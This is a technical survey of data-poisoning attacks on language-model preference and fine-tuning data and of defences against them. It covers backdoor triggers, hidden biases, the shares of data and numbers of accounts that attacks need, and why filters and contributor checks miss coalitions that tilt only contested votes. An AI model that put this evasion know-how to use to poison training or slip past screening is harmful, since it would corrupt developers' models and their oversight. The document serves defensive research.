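The bound gives a minimum success rate, so a group may succeed more often. It can also overestimate the success of very small groups, because a perfect classifier would learn from a single example, while real models failed to learn from 100 poisoned documents. It applies to labelled items rather than preference pairs. Hardt and colleagues tested their theory on tens of thousands of freelancers' résumés and found that very small groups could steer a language model that sorted the résumés by skill.

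### Shares reported for preference data

In 2023 Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr studied an attacker in a red-teaming pool who adds a secret trigger to harmful prompts and marks the more harmful answer as the better one. The attacker wants to create a universal backdoor, which makes the model comply with any harmful request that contains the trigger. *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) reports that this attack required poisoning at least 4% of the preference data when the developer trained the model with PPO.

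In work first released in 2024, Pathmanathan and colleagues achieved a similar effect against DPO with 0.5% of the data, or about 212 pairs out of 42,537. They chose the pairs by training a model on the clean data and using it to find those whose labels would have the most influence. GPT-4 then rated the poisoned model's answers for harm on a scale from 1 to 5. The chosen pairs produced an average rating of 3.42, compared with 2.26 for a random 0.5% of the data. Random pairs reached 3.43 only at 4% of the data.

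Coalition members can't train a model on data they have never seen, so 4% is the more realistic figure for them. Using another model to choose the pairs might not help much, because the most influential pairs for Llama 2 hardly overlapped with those for Mistral or Gemma.

In *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) flipped an even smaller share of the labels, 0.3% of a dataset of about 30,000 pairs, or roughly 90. This made a reward model rank one chosen response above or below nearly all others. The dataset contains many near-identical responses, so a few flips could cover most of those that resembled the target. They ran this experiment only once. In other areas, such as simulated robots and video games, some attacks failed about half the time even with 10% of the labels flipped.

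In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) poisoned a much larger share of the data, with less effect. They used DPO to train two models to speak negatively about AI whenever the subject came up, with 10% of the pairs poisoned. On new prompts about AI, one model did so in 30% of its answers and the other in 7%, up from 1% before training.

The table compares these results with those of Fu et al. and Sanderson et al. The rows marked "history" contain results from before 2025, on models that are now several generations old.

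| Study | Model | Training method | Goal | Poisoned share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr, 2023 (history) | Llama 2 | PPO | Comply with harmful requests after a trigger | At least 4% | Harmful answers |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues, 2024 (history) | Llama 2 7B | DPO | Same | 0.5%, selected using a trained model | Harm rated 3.42 out of 5 |
| Wu and colleagues, 2024 (history) | LLaMA-7B | Reward model only | Raise or lower the score of one response | 0.3% | Nearly 100% success |
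| Fu and colleagues, 2025 | Llama-3-8B | DPO | Mention Tesla after a trigger | 3% | 6 to 97 points more mentions with the triggers described above |
| Sanderson and colleagues, 2026 | Qwen3 1.7B | DPO | Comply with harmful requests after a trigger | 2% | 100% success |
| Wu and colleagues, 2026 | Pythia-2.8B and Qwen2.5-7B | DPO | Speak negatively about AI when the subject arises | 10% | 30% and 7% success |

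The narrowest goal, changing the score of one response, takes the smallest share of contributions. The 2026 BenchDoor result is the closest to a value shift, because its trigger is a whole subject that users might raise at any time. It also shows that a model can learn the preference in the poisoned votes without acting on it. After training, both models gave the negative answer a higher probability than its neutral alternative in about 99% of the poisoned pairs, but they seldom wrote negative answers of their own.

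Poisoned example answers worked better in the same study. When Wu and colleagues poisoned 10% of a supervised fine-tuning set, the model trained on it labelled almost every new text about AI as negative. The task may explain part of the difference, because choosing a label is easier than volunteering an opinion. They also ran each experiment only once.

Poisoning without a trigger takes a much larger share of the data. Pathmanathan and colleagues tried to make Mistral 7B generally more harmful by flipping the labels on 25% or 50% of the pairs. Flipping a carefully selected 25% had about the same effect as flipping a random 50%. These large shares fit the voting formula, because honest contributors cover harmful requests thoroughly and usually prefer the safer answer.

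### Poison spread over two stages

Hardt and colleagues' bound describes a group that acts on one dataset, but experiments by Sanderson and colleagues show that the number of poisoned examples needed in one stage of training can depend on what happened in another. The researchers fine-tuned models on 24,500 example answers, including 4,500 refusals of harmful requests, and poisoned only refusals. Before preference training, 90 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 90%. This number is close to those in Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning tests.

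The table shows how the success rate after DPO depended on the poison in each stage, for Qwen3 1.7B. The numbers of pairs are based on the assumption that Sanderson and colleagues used the same 42,537 pairs as Pathmanathan and colleagues.

| Poisoned refusals | Flipped preference pairs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4% (180) | None | 0% |
| None | 1.5% (about 640) | 92.8% |
| 2% (90) | 0.5% (about 210) | 60.8% |
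| 0.5% (about 23) | 1% (about 425) | 100% |

Sanderson and colleagues treat the second and fourth rows as equal budgets of 1.5%, but the percentages refer to different totals. The combined attack used fewer items, about 450 against 640. With DPO, the preference attack was already strong on its own, and the second stage made it somewhat stronger.

With PPO, poisoning 2% of the refusals and poisoning 5% of the reward model's pairs each had little effect alone, but the two attacks worked together. A round of clean DPO between the two stages largely stopped this.

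A limit that is safe for one dataset may therefore not be safe for the whole process. About 23 bad example answers had no lasting effect on their own, but they reduced the number of flipped pairs needed later.

### From shares to accounts

The number of accounts needed to poison a given share of the data depends on the size of the workforce. Wu and colleagues point out that 70 annotators produced the roughly 330,000 pairs in the collection behind their 2024 experiment. If all 70 did similar amounts of work, four of them could have poisoned nearly 6% of the pairs. In the running example, 6% would take 300 accounts.

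Wu and colleagues therefore recommend using many annotators and giving each a small part of the work. This makes a few dishonest annotators much less dangerous, but it protects less against one party that can buy dozens of accounts.

Recruiting more contributors also does little against an attack that needs a fixed number of poisoned items. If each contributor supplies 20 example answers, a backdoor that takes 90 poisoned examples needs five accounts. It would still need about five if the developer recruited 50,000 contributors instead of 5,000. By contrast, a coalition that wanted to keep a 5% share of the votes would have to grow from 250 accounts to 2,500.

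For a coalition that tilts votes, the number of accounts also depends on the tilt. To match the running example's shift of $\varepsilon\delta = 0.015$ in a pool of 5,000 accounts, the number it needs is

$$5{,}000 \times \frac{0.015}{\delta} = \frac{75}{\delta}.$$

At the maximum tilt of 0.5, where members choose the attribute every time, the coalition needs 150 accounts. It needs 250 at a tilt of 0.3 and 750 at 0.1. A member with a tilt of 0.1 chooses the attribute 12 times out of 20 on average, and about one honest contributor in four would choose it at least that often by chance. At a tilt of 0.3 the average is 16 times, which only about one honest contributor in 170 would reach. Lowering the tilt from 0.3 to 0.1 therefore makes each account look much more ordinary, but the coalition has to obtain 500 more accounts and keep them active.

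The number can be far smaller if the coalition targets only one topic. Suppose 1% of the 100,000 comparisons touch on it. A 5% share of those 1,000 comparisons is 50 labels. Three accounts could supply them if contributors choose their own tasks. If the platform assigns tasks at random, five accounts together see only one such comparison on average, so collecting 50 labels takes about 250 accounts.

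Such a small attack would be unreliable. With a tilt of 0.3, 50 labels add 15 votes for the attribute, but chance alone typically moves the total by about 16 when 1,000 votes are otherwise evenly split. Chance could easily cancel the coalition's effect, or double it. Members who always voted for the attribute would add 25 votes, which still wouldn't guarantee a majority.

Random assignment is therefore an easy way to protect rare topics in paid annotation. It can't be used for votes from chatbot users, because they choose the topic when they write the prompt.

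## What filtering example by example catches and misses

A per-sample filter keeps or drops each training item based on that item alone. It works well on items that honest contributors would almost never submit, such as a helpful answer to a request for bomb-making instructions. The items in a distributed attack are harder to filter because honest contributors often submit similar ones.

### What the filters look for

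*High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that many documented training pipelines combine two checks. A moderation model, such as Meta's Llama Guard, labels each item as safe or unsafe. A quality scorer, such as DataMan, rates the text, and the developer keeps the highest-rated items. Researchers have also adapted several other scores to look for poisoned items.

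| Filter | What makes an item suspicious |
|---|---|
| Content moderation | A classifier labels it harmful |
| Quality score | A scoring model gives it a low rating |
| Perplexity | A language model finds the text improbable |
| High loss | The model in training still finds the answer surprising after it has learned most others |
| Word frequency | It contains words that are much more common in this dataset than in a trusted one |
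| Embedding outlier | Its meaning is unlike that of trusted items |
| Language-model judge | A chatbot with written instructions calls it suspicious |
| Internal features | It produces activity inside a model that resembles an unwanted behaviour |

In *Insider Training*, a study from the London research programme LASR Labs, Draganov, Bhongade and colleagues converted each item into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. They flagged items that lay closer to their neighbours in the suspect dataset than to anything in a clean one. They also had GPT-5-mini read the whole dataset, list suspicious themes, and then check each item against the list. Filters like these use the rest of the dataset for comparison, but their decisions are still based on each item's content, not on who submitted it.

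### How much one item can reveal

In the running example, 51,500 of the 100,000 labels favour the attribute, and 4,000 of those come from the coalition. The probability that one such label is the coalition's is

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.8}{0.515} \approx 7.8\%,$$

compared with 5% for a label picked at random. No rule that sees only one label can do better. Only 1,500 of the 4,000 are extra votes, and nothing distinguishes them from the rest.

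The same argument works for any kind of item. Suppose that no item is more than $c$ times as likely to come from a coalition member as from an honest contributor. Before looking at an item, the odds that it is the coalition's are $\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$. Looking at it can multiply those odds by at most $c$, so

$$P(\text{coalition} \mid \text{item}) \le \frac{\varepsilon c}{1 - \varepsilon + \varepsilon c}.$$

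In the running example, $c$ is $0.8/0.5 = 1.6$, which gives 7.8% again. An item is more likely than not to come from the coalition only if $c$ exceeds $(1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon$. This threshold is 19 when the coalition's share is 5% and 999 when it is 0.1%.

The value of $c$ depends on honest contributors as much as on the attacker. In the earlier example, only 5% of honest raters preferred weapon-building instructions to a refusal, so $c = 0.8/0.05 = 16$, and a vote for the instructions has a 46% chance of coming from the coalition. A filter therefore works best where honest contributors agree and worst on the near-ties where a small coalition can change the outcome.

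A filter that drops a fraction $f$ of honest items can drop at most a fraction $cf$ of the coalition's. With $c = 1.6$, a developer willing to lose 10% of the honest labels can remove at most 16% of the coalition's.

Written answers contain more evidence than votes, so $c$ can be much larger for them. A trigger word that no honest contributor uses makes $c$ very large. To keep $c$ small, an attacker has to submit what honest contributors would submit, and some methods come close. Logit-linear selection, for instance, uses real preference pairs with honest verdicts.

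Li and colleagues prove a related result for quality scores. Suppose an attacker can turn ordinary items into poisoned ones without changing any item's score $Q$ by more than $\delta$. Then for every cut-off $\tau$,

$$P(Q_{\text{poisoned}} \ge \tau) \ge P(Q_{\text{ordinary}} \ge \tau + \delta).$$

If 70% of ordinary items clear the cut-off by at least $\delta$, at least 70% of the poisoned ones will pass too.

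### The cost of false alarms

When poison is rare, even an accurate filter usually flags more honest items than poisoned ones. Suppose 100 of 100,000 items are poisoned, and a filter catches 90% of the poisoned items but wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. It flags 90 poisoned items and 999 honest ones, so only about 8% of its flags are correct.

If the developer drops every flagged item, that removes nine-tenths of the poison and only 1% of the honest data, which is a good trade. But suspending everyone who submitted a flagged item would mostly punish innocent people.

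The higher a filter's recall, the share of poison it catches, the more examples and accounts an attacker needs. If only one in ten poisoned examples survived the filter, the backdoor that took 90 examples from five accounts would take about 900 from 45.

Some recent filters come close to these figures on known attacks. *TraceGuard* (2026), a filter for data that combines images and text, caught an average of 98.4% of the poison across 19 datasets, with 5.4% false alarms. The best older filter in the same comparison caught 46.9%, with 23% false alarms. If only 0.1% of the data were poisoned, fewer than 2% of TraceGuard's flags would be correct, but it would miss only about two of every 100 poisoned items. *GradSentry* (2026) filters examples by the changes they would make to a model's weights. On the four unpoisoned datasets in its tests, it kept an average of 97.17% of the examples.

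These rates may not hold on other kinds of data. In *Insider Training*, Draganov and colleagues set a word-frequency filter's cut-off so that it flagged 10% of clean, ordinary instructions. It then flagged 77.6% of a clean dataset of harmful requests, the kind developers use to teach refusal. The embedding filter flagged 13.6% at the same setting. A developer who used the word-frequency filter with one cut-off for a whole crowdsourced pool could lose most of the red-teaming data.

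### What filters stop

Filters are good at catching explicitly harmful examples. Li and colleagues found that Llama Guard flagged 87 of 100 overtly harmful training examples. They also mixed the 100 examples with 1,900 ordinary ones and used DataMan to remove the examples with the lowest quality scores. Removing 10% of the data eliminated 70 of the harmful examples, and removing 30% eliminated 94.

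The models trained on the filtered data were safer as well. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average harmfulness of Llama-2-7B-Chat's answers fell from 4.42 without filtering to 2.50 after the 30% cut. A model trained on clean data with the same cut scored 2.28, so the filter undid most of the damage.

Simple checks also remove crude backdoors. In *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026), a word-frequency filter and a language-model judge each caught every example that contained the made-up trigger word "BadMagick". When the judge was told what to look for, it also caught every example in a dataset built to give a model Hitler's persona. Removing duplicates is another easy precaution, and it prevents a contributor from submitting one effective example hundreds of times.

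Even a filter that catches nothing can be useful if it forces attackers to use weaker examples. Li and colleagues tested two sets of 100 harmless-looking examples that earlier research had linked to weaker refusals. Llama Guard flagged none of the 200, and most survived DataMan even when it removed 70% of the data. But in the unfiltered mixture, these sets raised Llama 2's harmfulness score only to 2.35 and 2.51, compared with 2.25 for clean data and 4.42 for the overtly harmful set.

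That advantage shrinks if the attacker can optimise examples against the filter. Li and colleagues also tested such examples, and at least 91% of them survived when DataMan removed 90% of the data. The filter deleted nearly all the clean examples, so the poisoned share grew from 5% to about 45% (about 91 of the remaining 200 examples). Llama 2's harmfulness rose from 2.55 to 3.30. Strict filtering can therefore be worse than no filtering if the filter scores poisoned examples higher than clean ones.

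### Poison that looks normal, or better than normal

Quality scores measure how a text is written more than whether it is correct. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) tested a quality classifier for web pages on faulty material from the Poison Fountain campaign. The classifier rated 42.6% of this material as good enough to keep, but only 11.2% of real English web pages. The study also ran three published poison datasets through the filters that developers use on web text. Poisoned and clean versions passed at rates within 6.4 percentage points of each other. A perplexity filter removed some reviews that contained a rare trigger word, but published pipelines leave that filter out.

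Perplexity filters can also do worse than flagging items at random. In their BenchDoor study, Wu and colleagues set a filter to flag at most 5% of clean items, and it caught 2.8% of the poisoned items in a set of general-knowledge questions. The poisoned questions were typically more fluent than the clean ones.

Loss filters, as Wan and colleagues proposed them in 2023, rely on a model learning its ordinary task faster than the poison, so poisoned items should still have a high loss after some training. Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh (2025), in *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*, tested this on 10,000 items, 1% of which taught the model to refuse questions about a chosen topic. Dropping the half of the data with the highest loss removed 48% of the poison, about as much as deleting half at random would. Al Mamun and colleagues suggest that the model learned these items easily because it could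 already refuse requests.

Wu and colleagues got an even worse result when they measured how often a poisoned item had a higher loss than a clean one. A figure of 50% would mean that loss was useless as a signal, and they found 2.9%, 0% and 0% across three tasks. In two of the tasks, a filter that removed the highest-loss items first would have deleted every clean item before any poison. Removing the lowest-loss items first would have worked very well, but a developer would have to know that beforehand. The same rule would have failed against the refusals that Al Mamun and colleagues tested, and against the poison that Wan and colleagues had in mind, it would tend to delete the clean items and keep the poison.

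In the running example, too, a loss filter would strengthen the coalition's effect. A reward model that has learned the pooled labels gives the attribute a 51.5% chance of winning, so the loss is $-\ln 0.515 \approx 0.66$ for a vote for the attribute and $-\ln 0.485 \approx 0.72$ for a vote against it. The filter would therefore delete votes against the attribute first, and most of those votes are honest.

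In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) ran the test closest to a real crowdsourced pool. They mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 honest ones from a mathematics dataset. The poison was meant to make the trained model reveal other contributors' questions, and each example looked like ordinary mathematics material. They tried three outlier detectors on the questions, the answers and both together, and they also tried a language-model judge.

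Five of these ten set-ups found no poison. The best, a detector applied to the answers, caught 38.8% of the poison, and 36.9% of its flags were correct. Its F1 score, which combines those two figures, was 0.378 out of 1. Random flags would have been correct only about 2% of the time, so the detector had found a real signal. But it missed 61 of the 100 poisoned examples, and Souly and colleagues could plant a simple backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo with about that many. The judge had an F1 score of 0.024, and its flags were correct slightly less often than random ones.

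How well a filter works also depends on what the attacker is promoting. In one attack in *Insider Training*, a quarter of the reinforcement learning prompts encouraged the model to discuss either turkeys or the United Kingdom. The embedding filter caught 68% of the turkey prompts but only 6% of the United Kingdom prompts, with at most 1% false alarms in either case. In Alpaca, which supplied the rest of the prompts, 0.1% of items mention turkeys and 2.2% mention the United Kingdom. The turkey prompts probably stood out as a cluster because honest data contains so few of them, which would make $c$ large. A coalition promoting a common subject would have more honest data to blend in with.

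### Phantom Transfer

Knowing exactly what an attacker wants doesn't necessarily help a defender filter out poisoned examples. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov and colleagues tested filters on training data made up of short answers to everyday instructions. The data gave a model a hidden bias in favor of Catholicism, Stalin, Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom. The effect resembles subliminal learning, but it transfers easily between unrelated models.

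A judge given a full description of the attack, including the target and examples of what to look for, flagged between 1.4% and 5.8% of the poisoned items, depending on the target. A judge without this information flagged at most 1.2% of the poisoned items, although it had flagged 7.8% of a clean dataset. The word-frequency filters flagged 4.1% to 5.4% of the poisoned items, while the basic version flagged 3.6% of clean data.

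Filtering therefore changed the trained models very little. After the informed judge had filtered the data, GPT-4.1 still named Reagan in 64% of its answers to questions about its favourites, compared with 80% when a random tenth of the data was deleted instead. Four methods based on embeddings also failed. A classifier trained on samples of the poison eliminated the effect of the Stalin dataset but failed against the others.

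Draganov and colleagues count 11 defences that the attack survived, including the random deletion. They say even the strongest reduced the effect only marginally, but that understates how much paraphrasing helped, in which another model rewrites every answer. For GPT-4.1 Mini, paraphrasing more than halved the effect for three of the four targets, for example from 78% to 24% for Reagan, but the rate rose for the fourth, the United Kingdom.

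The test was also harsher than a crowdsourced pool would be, because every item in these datasets was poisoned. Several of the embedding methods look for a minority that differs from the rest, and these datasets had no clean majority to compare with. The attack's effect depended on the poisoned share of the data. When the researchers added clean items, 2,000 poisoned items among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000 (both 40%). A coalition that supplied 5% of a pool would probably have much less effect. In a version with a trigger, half of the data was clean, and the attack still survived the informed judge and paraphrasing.

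### Scores from a model's internal features

Other filters measure how an item affects a model's internal activations, which can expose effects that a reader would miss. In *DataShield*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) applied this method to ordinary, unpoisoned instruction data, which can still weaken a model's safety training. They found that a model trained on such data could still recognise harmful requests but had become more inclined to comply with any request.

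DataShield starts with 100 harmful requests, each paired with one answer that complies and one that refuses. The average difference between the two sets of activations gives a direction, $v$, that represents compliance. Each training item then gets the score

$$(h_{\text{new}} - h_{\text{old}}) \cdot v,$$

where $h_{\text{new}}$ is the average activation for the answer in the training data and $h_{\text{old}}$ is the one for the answer the model would have given by itself. A high score means that the item pushes the model towards compliance.

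Zhang and colleagues used DataShield to remove the 20% of items with the highest scores from sets of 10,000. In one safety test, Llama 3.1 gave harmful answers to 11% of the requests before training, 61.75% after training on all the Alpaca items, and 32.5% after training on the filtered set. Filtering helped less when Llama 3 was trained on Dolly, another instruction dataset. Harmful answers fell from 79% to 60%, still far above the 12.75% measured before training. These tests involved no attacker, so they don't show how DataShield would perform against items written to avoid a high score.

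In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) applied a similar idea to preference pairs. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's activations down into features that people can often interpret. From 16,384 features in a reward model, they kept 32 that were clearly about safety. A pair scores high if its preferred answer activates the safe features more, and the unsafe features less, than its rejected answer does.

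Dropping the lowest-scoring 4% of about 102,000 pairs raised a small reward model's safety score from 92.30 to 94.20 out of 100, and a larger one's from 94.86 to 96.46. Dropping a random 4% instead gave scores of 92.97 and 94.32, respectively. Removing more than 4% brought no further gain, perhaps because the filter had started deleting useful borderline cases.

SAFER's experiments tested data cleaning, but the score should also expose some deliberate label flips. Reversing a label swaps the preferred and rejected answers, which turns a very high score into a very low one. A coalition that reversed the clearest safety verdicts would therefore move those pairs to the bottom of the ranking. This prediction assumes the developer trained the scoring model on data the coalition had not reached, and Shi and colleagues did not test it.

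Both methods detect only safety problems, so they would miss a preference for a brand or a political party. A developer could build a score for another trait but would have to guess which one. A correct guess could help a great deal. Hu and colleagues used logit-linear selection to keep the top 3.4% of the pairs in their collection. If a coalition submitted only pairs like these, its pairs would be about 30 times as likely to score this high as those from honest contributors. At a coalition share of 5%, a developer who computed the same score and flagged every pair in this range would be right about 61% of the time, and dropping the flagged pairs would remove only 3.4% of the honest data.

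## Scoring each contributor over all their work

One vote for the coalition's attribute is weak evidence against the account that cast it, but twenty votes can be strong evidence. A contributor-level test pools everything an account has submitted before judging any of it. Take an account in the running example that chose the attribute 16 times out of 20. A coalition member chooses it 80% of the time and an honest contributor 50%, so this record is

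$$\left(\frac{0.8}{0.5}\right)^{16}\left(\frac{0.2}{0.5}\right)^{4} \approx 47$$

times as likely to come from a coalition member. That likelihood ratio raises the probability of membership from 5% to about 71%. A single vote for the attribute raised it only to 7.8%.

If the developer removed every account with 16 or more such votes, the coalition would lose about 157 of its 250 members and three-quarters of its 1,500 extra votes. Only about 28 of the 4,750 honest contributors would be removed. Short records are much weaker evidence. An account with four such votes out of five has also chosen the attribute 80% of the time, but its likelihood ratio is only 2.6.

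### How far an account stands out

If honest contributors are indifferent to the attribute, chance gives their vote shares a standard deviation of $1/(2\sqrt{k})$, where $k$ is the number of labels per account. Dividing the tilt by this figure gives a typical coalition member's test score:

$$z = \frac{\delta}{1/(2\sqrt{k})} = 2\delta\sqrt{k}.$$

With 20 labels, the score is 2.7 at a tilt of 0.3 and 0.9 at a tilt of 0.1.

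A score of 2.7 is less conclusive than it may seem, because the developer is testing thousands of accounts. A cut-off of 2 would flag about 110 honest contributors by chance, and a cut-off of about 3.5 would reduce that to one. A typical member reaches 3.5 after 34 labels at a tilt of 0.3, or 306 labels at a tilt of 0.1. A developer who doesn't know which attribute the coalition favours, and tests 100 of them, would need a cut-off of about 4.6. A typical member would reach that after 59 labels at a tilt of 0.3, or 529 at a tilt of 0.1.

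All this assumes that honest contributors are equally indifferent, and real people are not. Suppose their own rates of choosing the attribute average 50% with a standard deviation $\tau$ of 0.15, so that about two-thirds of them fall between 35% and 65%. The score becomes

$$z = \frac{\delta}{\sqrt{\tau^2 + (\tfrac{1}{4} - \tau^2)/k}}.$$

More labels shrink the second term under the square root but leave the first untouched, so the score can never pass $\delta/\tau$.

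| Labels per account | Tilt 0.3, identical honest contributors | Tilt 0.3, varied | Tilt 0.1, identical | Tilt 0.1, varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.7 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 6.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| 1,000 | 19.0 | 2.0 | 6.3 | 0.7 |
| No limit | No limit | 2.0 | No limit | 0.7 |

With this much variation and a bell-shaped spread of honest rates, about 7% of honest contributors, or more than 300 people, would choose the attribute at least 16 times out of 20, compared with 28 people before. The probability that an account with exactly 16 votes for the attribute belongs to the coalition drops from 71% to about 25%. With more data, the developer could measure very precisely how each person votes but still couldn't tell the reason for those votes.

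### Questions with known answers

Platforms usually score a contributor's general reliability instead of one attribute, so they don't have to guess what an attacker wants. The oldest method mixes in test questions whose answers the platform already knows. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, argue that good test questions have nearly certain answers and look like ordinary items. To find such questions, they ran a reward model over existing comparisons and kept those where it was most confident. On most of the six public datasets they tested, the model's preference matched the human label in more than 90% of the tenth of comparisons where it was most confident.

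They then compared these realistic questions with the kind common in surveys, which tell people which option to select. In an experiment with 90 annotators on Prolific, a site for recruiting study participants, those who got every test question right also labelled the other items more accurately than the rest. The gap was wider with the realistic questions, so those were better for identifying careful workers.

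Liu and colleagues recommend a few tens to a hundred test questions, which is more than an account's whole record in the running example. Their model also treats bad work as a lack of effort. A bonus for passing gives an annotator reason to work just hard enough to pass, and the payment scheme has to allow for that.

The platform leaves contested comparisons out of the test because it can't tell a thoughtful answer from a guess on a 50:50 question. A small coalition has the most influence on those comparisons. Its members aren't trying to save effort, so they can answer clear questions honestly and tilt their answers only on contested ones. An account that did this would pass however many test questions it faced.

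### Agreement with experts, and with oneself

Another option is to have an expert relabel some of a contributor's work. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, calculate that the two will agree with probability

$$\frac{1 + \bar{c}\,\eta}{2},$$

where $\eta$ is the contributor's attentiveness and $\bar{c}$ measures how strongly the expert and the general population lean the same way. On near-ties $\bar{c}$ is close to zero, so careful and careless contributors both agree with the expert about half the time.

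On three of the four preference datasets, even an ideal test would have needed 100 to 500 expert-checked labels per person to work reasonably well. A company that could pay for that much expert time could have the experts do the labelling instead. On the fourth dataset, where most preferences were clear, far fewer checks were enough.

Comparing contributors with each other costs less but is no better at detecting a tilt. On a near-tie, a coalition member agrees with an honest contributor with probability $0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.5$, the same as two honest contributors. Two coalition members agree 68% of the time. Tests on groups of accounts can look for that excess agreement, but an ordinary agreement score would rate the members slightly higher for it.

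A platform can test contributors without a shared standard by showing each person the same comparison twice and checking whether their choice stays the same. In the model of Liu, Wang and colleagues, the choice stays the same with probability $\tfrac{1}{2} + \eta(1-d)/2$, where $d$ allows for careful people who change their minds. The test also works on contested comparisons, as long as each person's own view is fairly stable.

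In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) question whether RLHF labels reflect genuine preferences. They suggest repeating 5% to 8% of items, with at least 20 others in between. In their example, repeating 5% adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. They say it takes 15 to 20 repeats to judge one person reliably. At a 5% repeat rate, an account would need about 300 labels to reach 15 repeats, and an account with 20 labels would have one.

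Repeated questions expose people who answer at random, but a member of the poisoning group who always chose the response with the target attribute would get a perfect score for consistency. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that an honest worker who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" is also perfectly consistent, but may be measuring something the developer did not intend.

### Estimating the truth and the workers together

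In 1979 A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a method that needs neither test questions nor an expert. It estimates the true labels and each worker's error rates in turn:

1. Take the majority answer on each item as a first estimate of the truth.
2. For each worker, work out how often they gave each label when the estimated truth was A, when it was B, and so on. The resulting table is the worker's confusion matrix.
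3. Estimate the true labels again, trusting workers more if their tables show few errors.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle.

In step 3, the probability that an item's true label is $t$ is proportional to

$$\pi_t \prod_j C^{(j)}_{t,\,y_j},$$

where $\pi_t$ is how common the label is overall and $C^{(j)}_{t,y_j}$ is the probability that worker $j$ gives the label they gave when the truth is $t$. Suppose A and B are equally common, a worker who is right 90% of the time says A, and two workers who are right 60% of the time say B. The odds in favour of A are $(0.9/0.1) \times (0.4/0.6)^2 = 4$. The algorithm therefore gives A an 80% chance, even though the majority chose B.

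Later versions describe workers or items in more detail. MACE, from 2013, assumes that a worker either knows the true label or falls back on a personal habit, such as always choosing "no". *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes GLAD, which gives worker $m$ an ability $\alpha_m$ and item $i$ an easiness $\beta_i$, and sets the chance of a correct label at $1/(1+e^{-\alpha_m\beta_i})$. When an item is very hard, this chance is close to 50% for everyone, so a wrong answer barely lowers a worker's estimated ability. That is fairer to honest workers, but it also means GLAD penalizes wrong labels least on the items a coalition would target.

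Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) applied the Dawid-Skene method to preference pairs in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*. They assumed that each pair has a true verdict: one answer is better, the other is better, or they tie. A contributor's reliability is their average probability of judging correctly across the three verdicts. They dropped the pairs that came out as ties and weighted the rest in training according to how far reliable contributors agreed.

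On MultiPref, a dataset with 10,461 comparisons from 227 people, the share of ties rose from 12% under ordinary voting to 29%. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, trained with DPO on the resulting data, won 46.6% of its comparisons on a benchmark of difficult user requests, up from 43.7% with standard DPO. A coalition has the most influence on close questions, so dropping ties might also weaken it, but Huang and colleagues didn't test this.

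The lowest scores in MultiPref belonged mainly to people who had labelled very few comparisons, so these scores reflected a lack of evidence more than bad work. The other dataset, HelpSteer2, has no contributor identifiers, so Huang and colleagues used each label's position in the record instead. This may have combined several people's work under one score.

The method also needs several labels for each item so that it can compare them, but the running example has only one label per comparison. Even with five labels each, a selective coalition would be hard to detect. On clear comparisons, its members would match the estimated truth as often as anyone else. On contested ones, the estimated truth would favour the attribute about half the time, so members would match it about half the time, as honest contributors do. The confusion matrix would not show the tilt either, because it sorts errors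 by which answer was better, not by which had the attribute.

A coalition with a local majority could make the method penalize honest workers. If 12 of the 20 red-teamers on a specialist topic belong to the coalition, the method would often start from the coalition's verdict, and later steps could mark the other eight as unreliable.

Cai and Li adapted the same alternating procedure to chatbot users, who normally give one vote on a comparison nobody else sees. They generated the two answers with models of unequal strength and estimated each user's attentiveness from how often the user preferred the stronger model's answer. In a test with 400 simulated users who cast 50 votes each, keeping the 80% who seemed most attentive raised the tuned model's win rate against the original by one to six percentage points.

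The method stops working if the models are equally good. It can also confuse an inattentive user with an attentive one whose prompts suit both models, unless the developer has a separate estimate of how often the stronger model should win. The simulated users' only fault was guessing. A real user who voted sensibly on everything except one political subject would look attentive.

### Tracing a bias back to its labels

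Influence functions start from the behaviour the developer wants and work back to the labels that damage it. For each training label, they estimate how the reward model's error on a small set of trusted examples would change if that label counted slightly more:

$$I = -\nabla L_{\text{trusted}}^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell.$$

Here $\nabla \ell$ is the gradient of the label's own training loss, $\nabla L_{\text{trusted}}$ is the gradient of the error on the trusted examples, and $H$ corrects for the curvature of the training loss. A positive score means the label increases the model's error on the trusted examples.

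Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, tested this on 15,000 preference pairs from HH-RLHF. In one test they flipped 6.56% of the labels to favour longer answers, and in another they flipped 4.17% to favour sycophantic ones. A flipped label had a higher influence score than an ordinary one 80% of the time for length and 71% for sycophancy, compared with 50% for guessing. Other scoring methods reached about 60%.

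They also looked for the length bias in the original, unaltered labels. Human reviewers judged that 47 of the 100 most suspicious labels were wrong, 38 were right and 15 were ties. They judged 13 of 100 randomly chosen labels to be wrong, so the method had found real errors.

Min and colleagues scored individual labels, but those scores could also be averaged for each account. The benefit can be roughly estimated. If the scores are bell-shaped, the 80% figure corresponds to a gap of about 1.2 standard deviations between flipped and ordinary labels. A member who flips 6 labels out of 20 would then average about 0.36 standard deviations above an honest contributor, for a test score of about 1.6. Counting votes for the attribute gave 2.7, but that requires the developer to define the attribute and find it in every answer, while influence functions need only examples of the right verdict.

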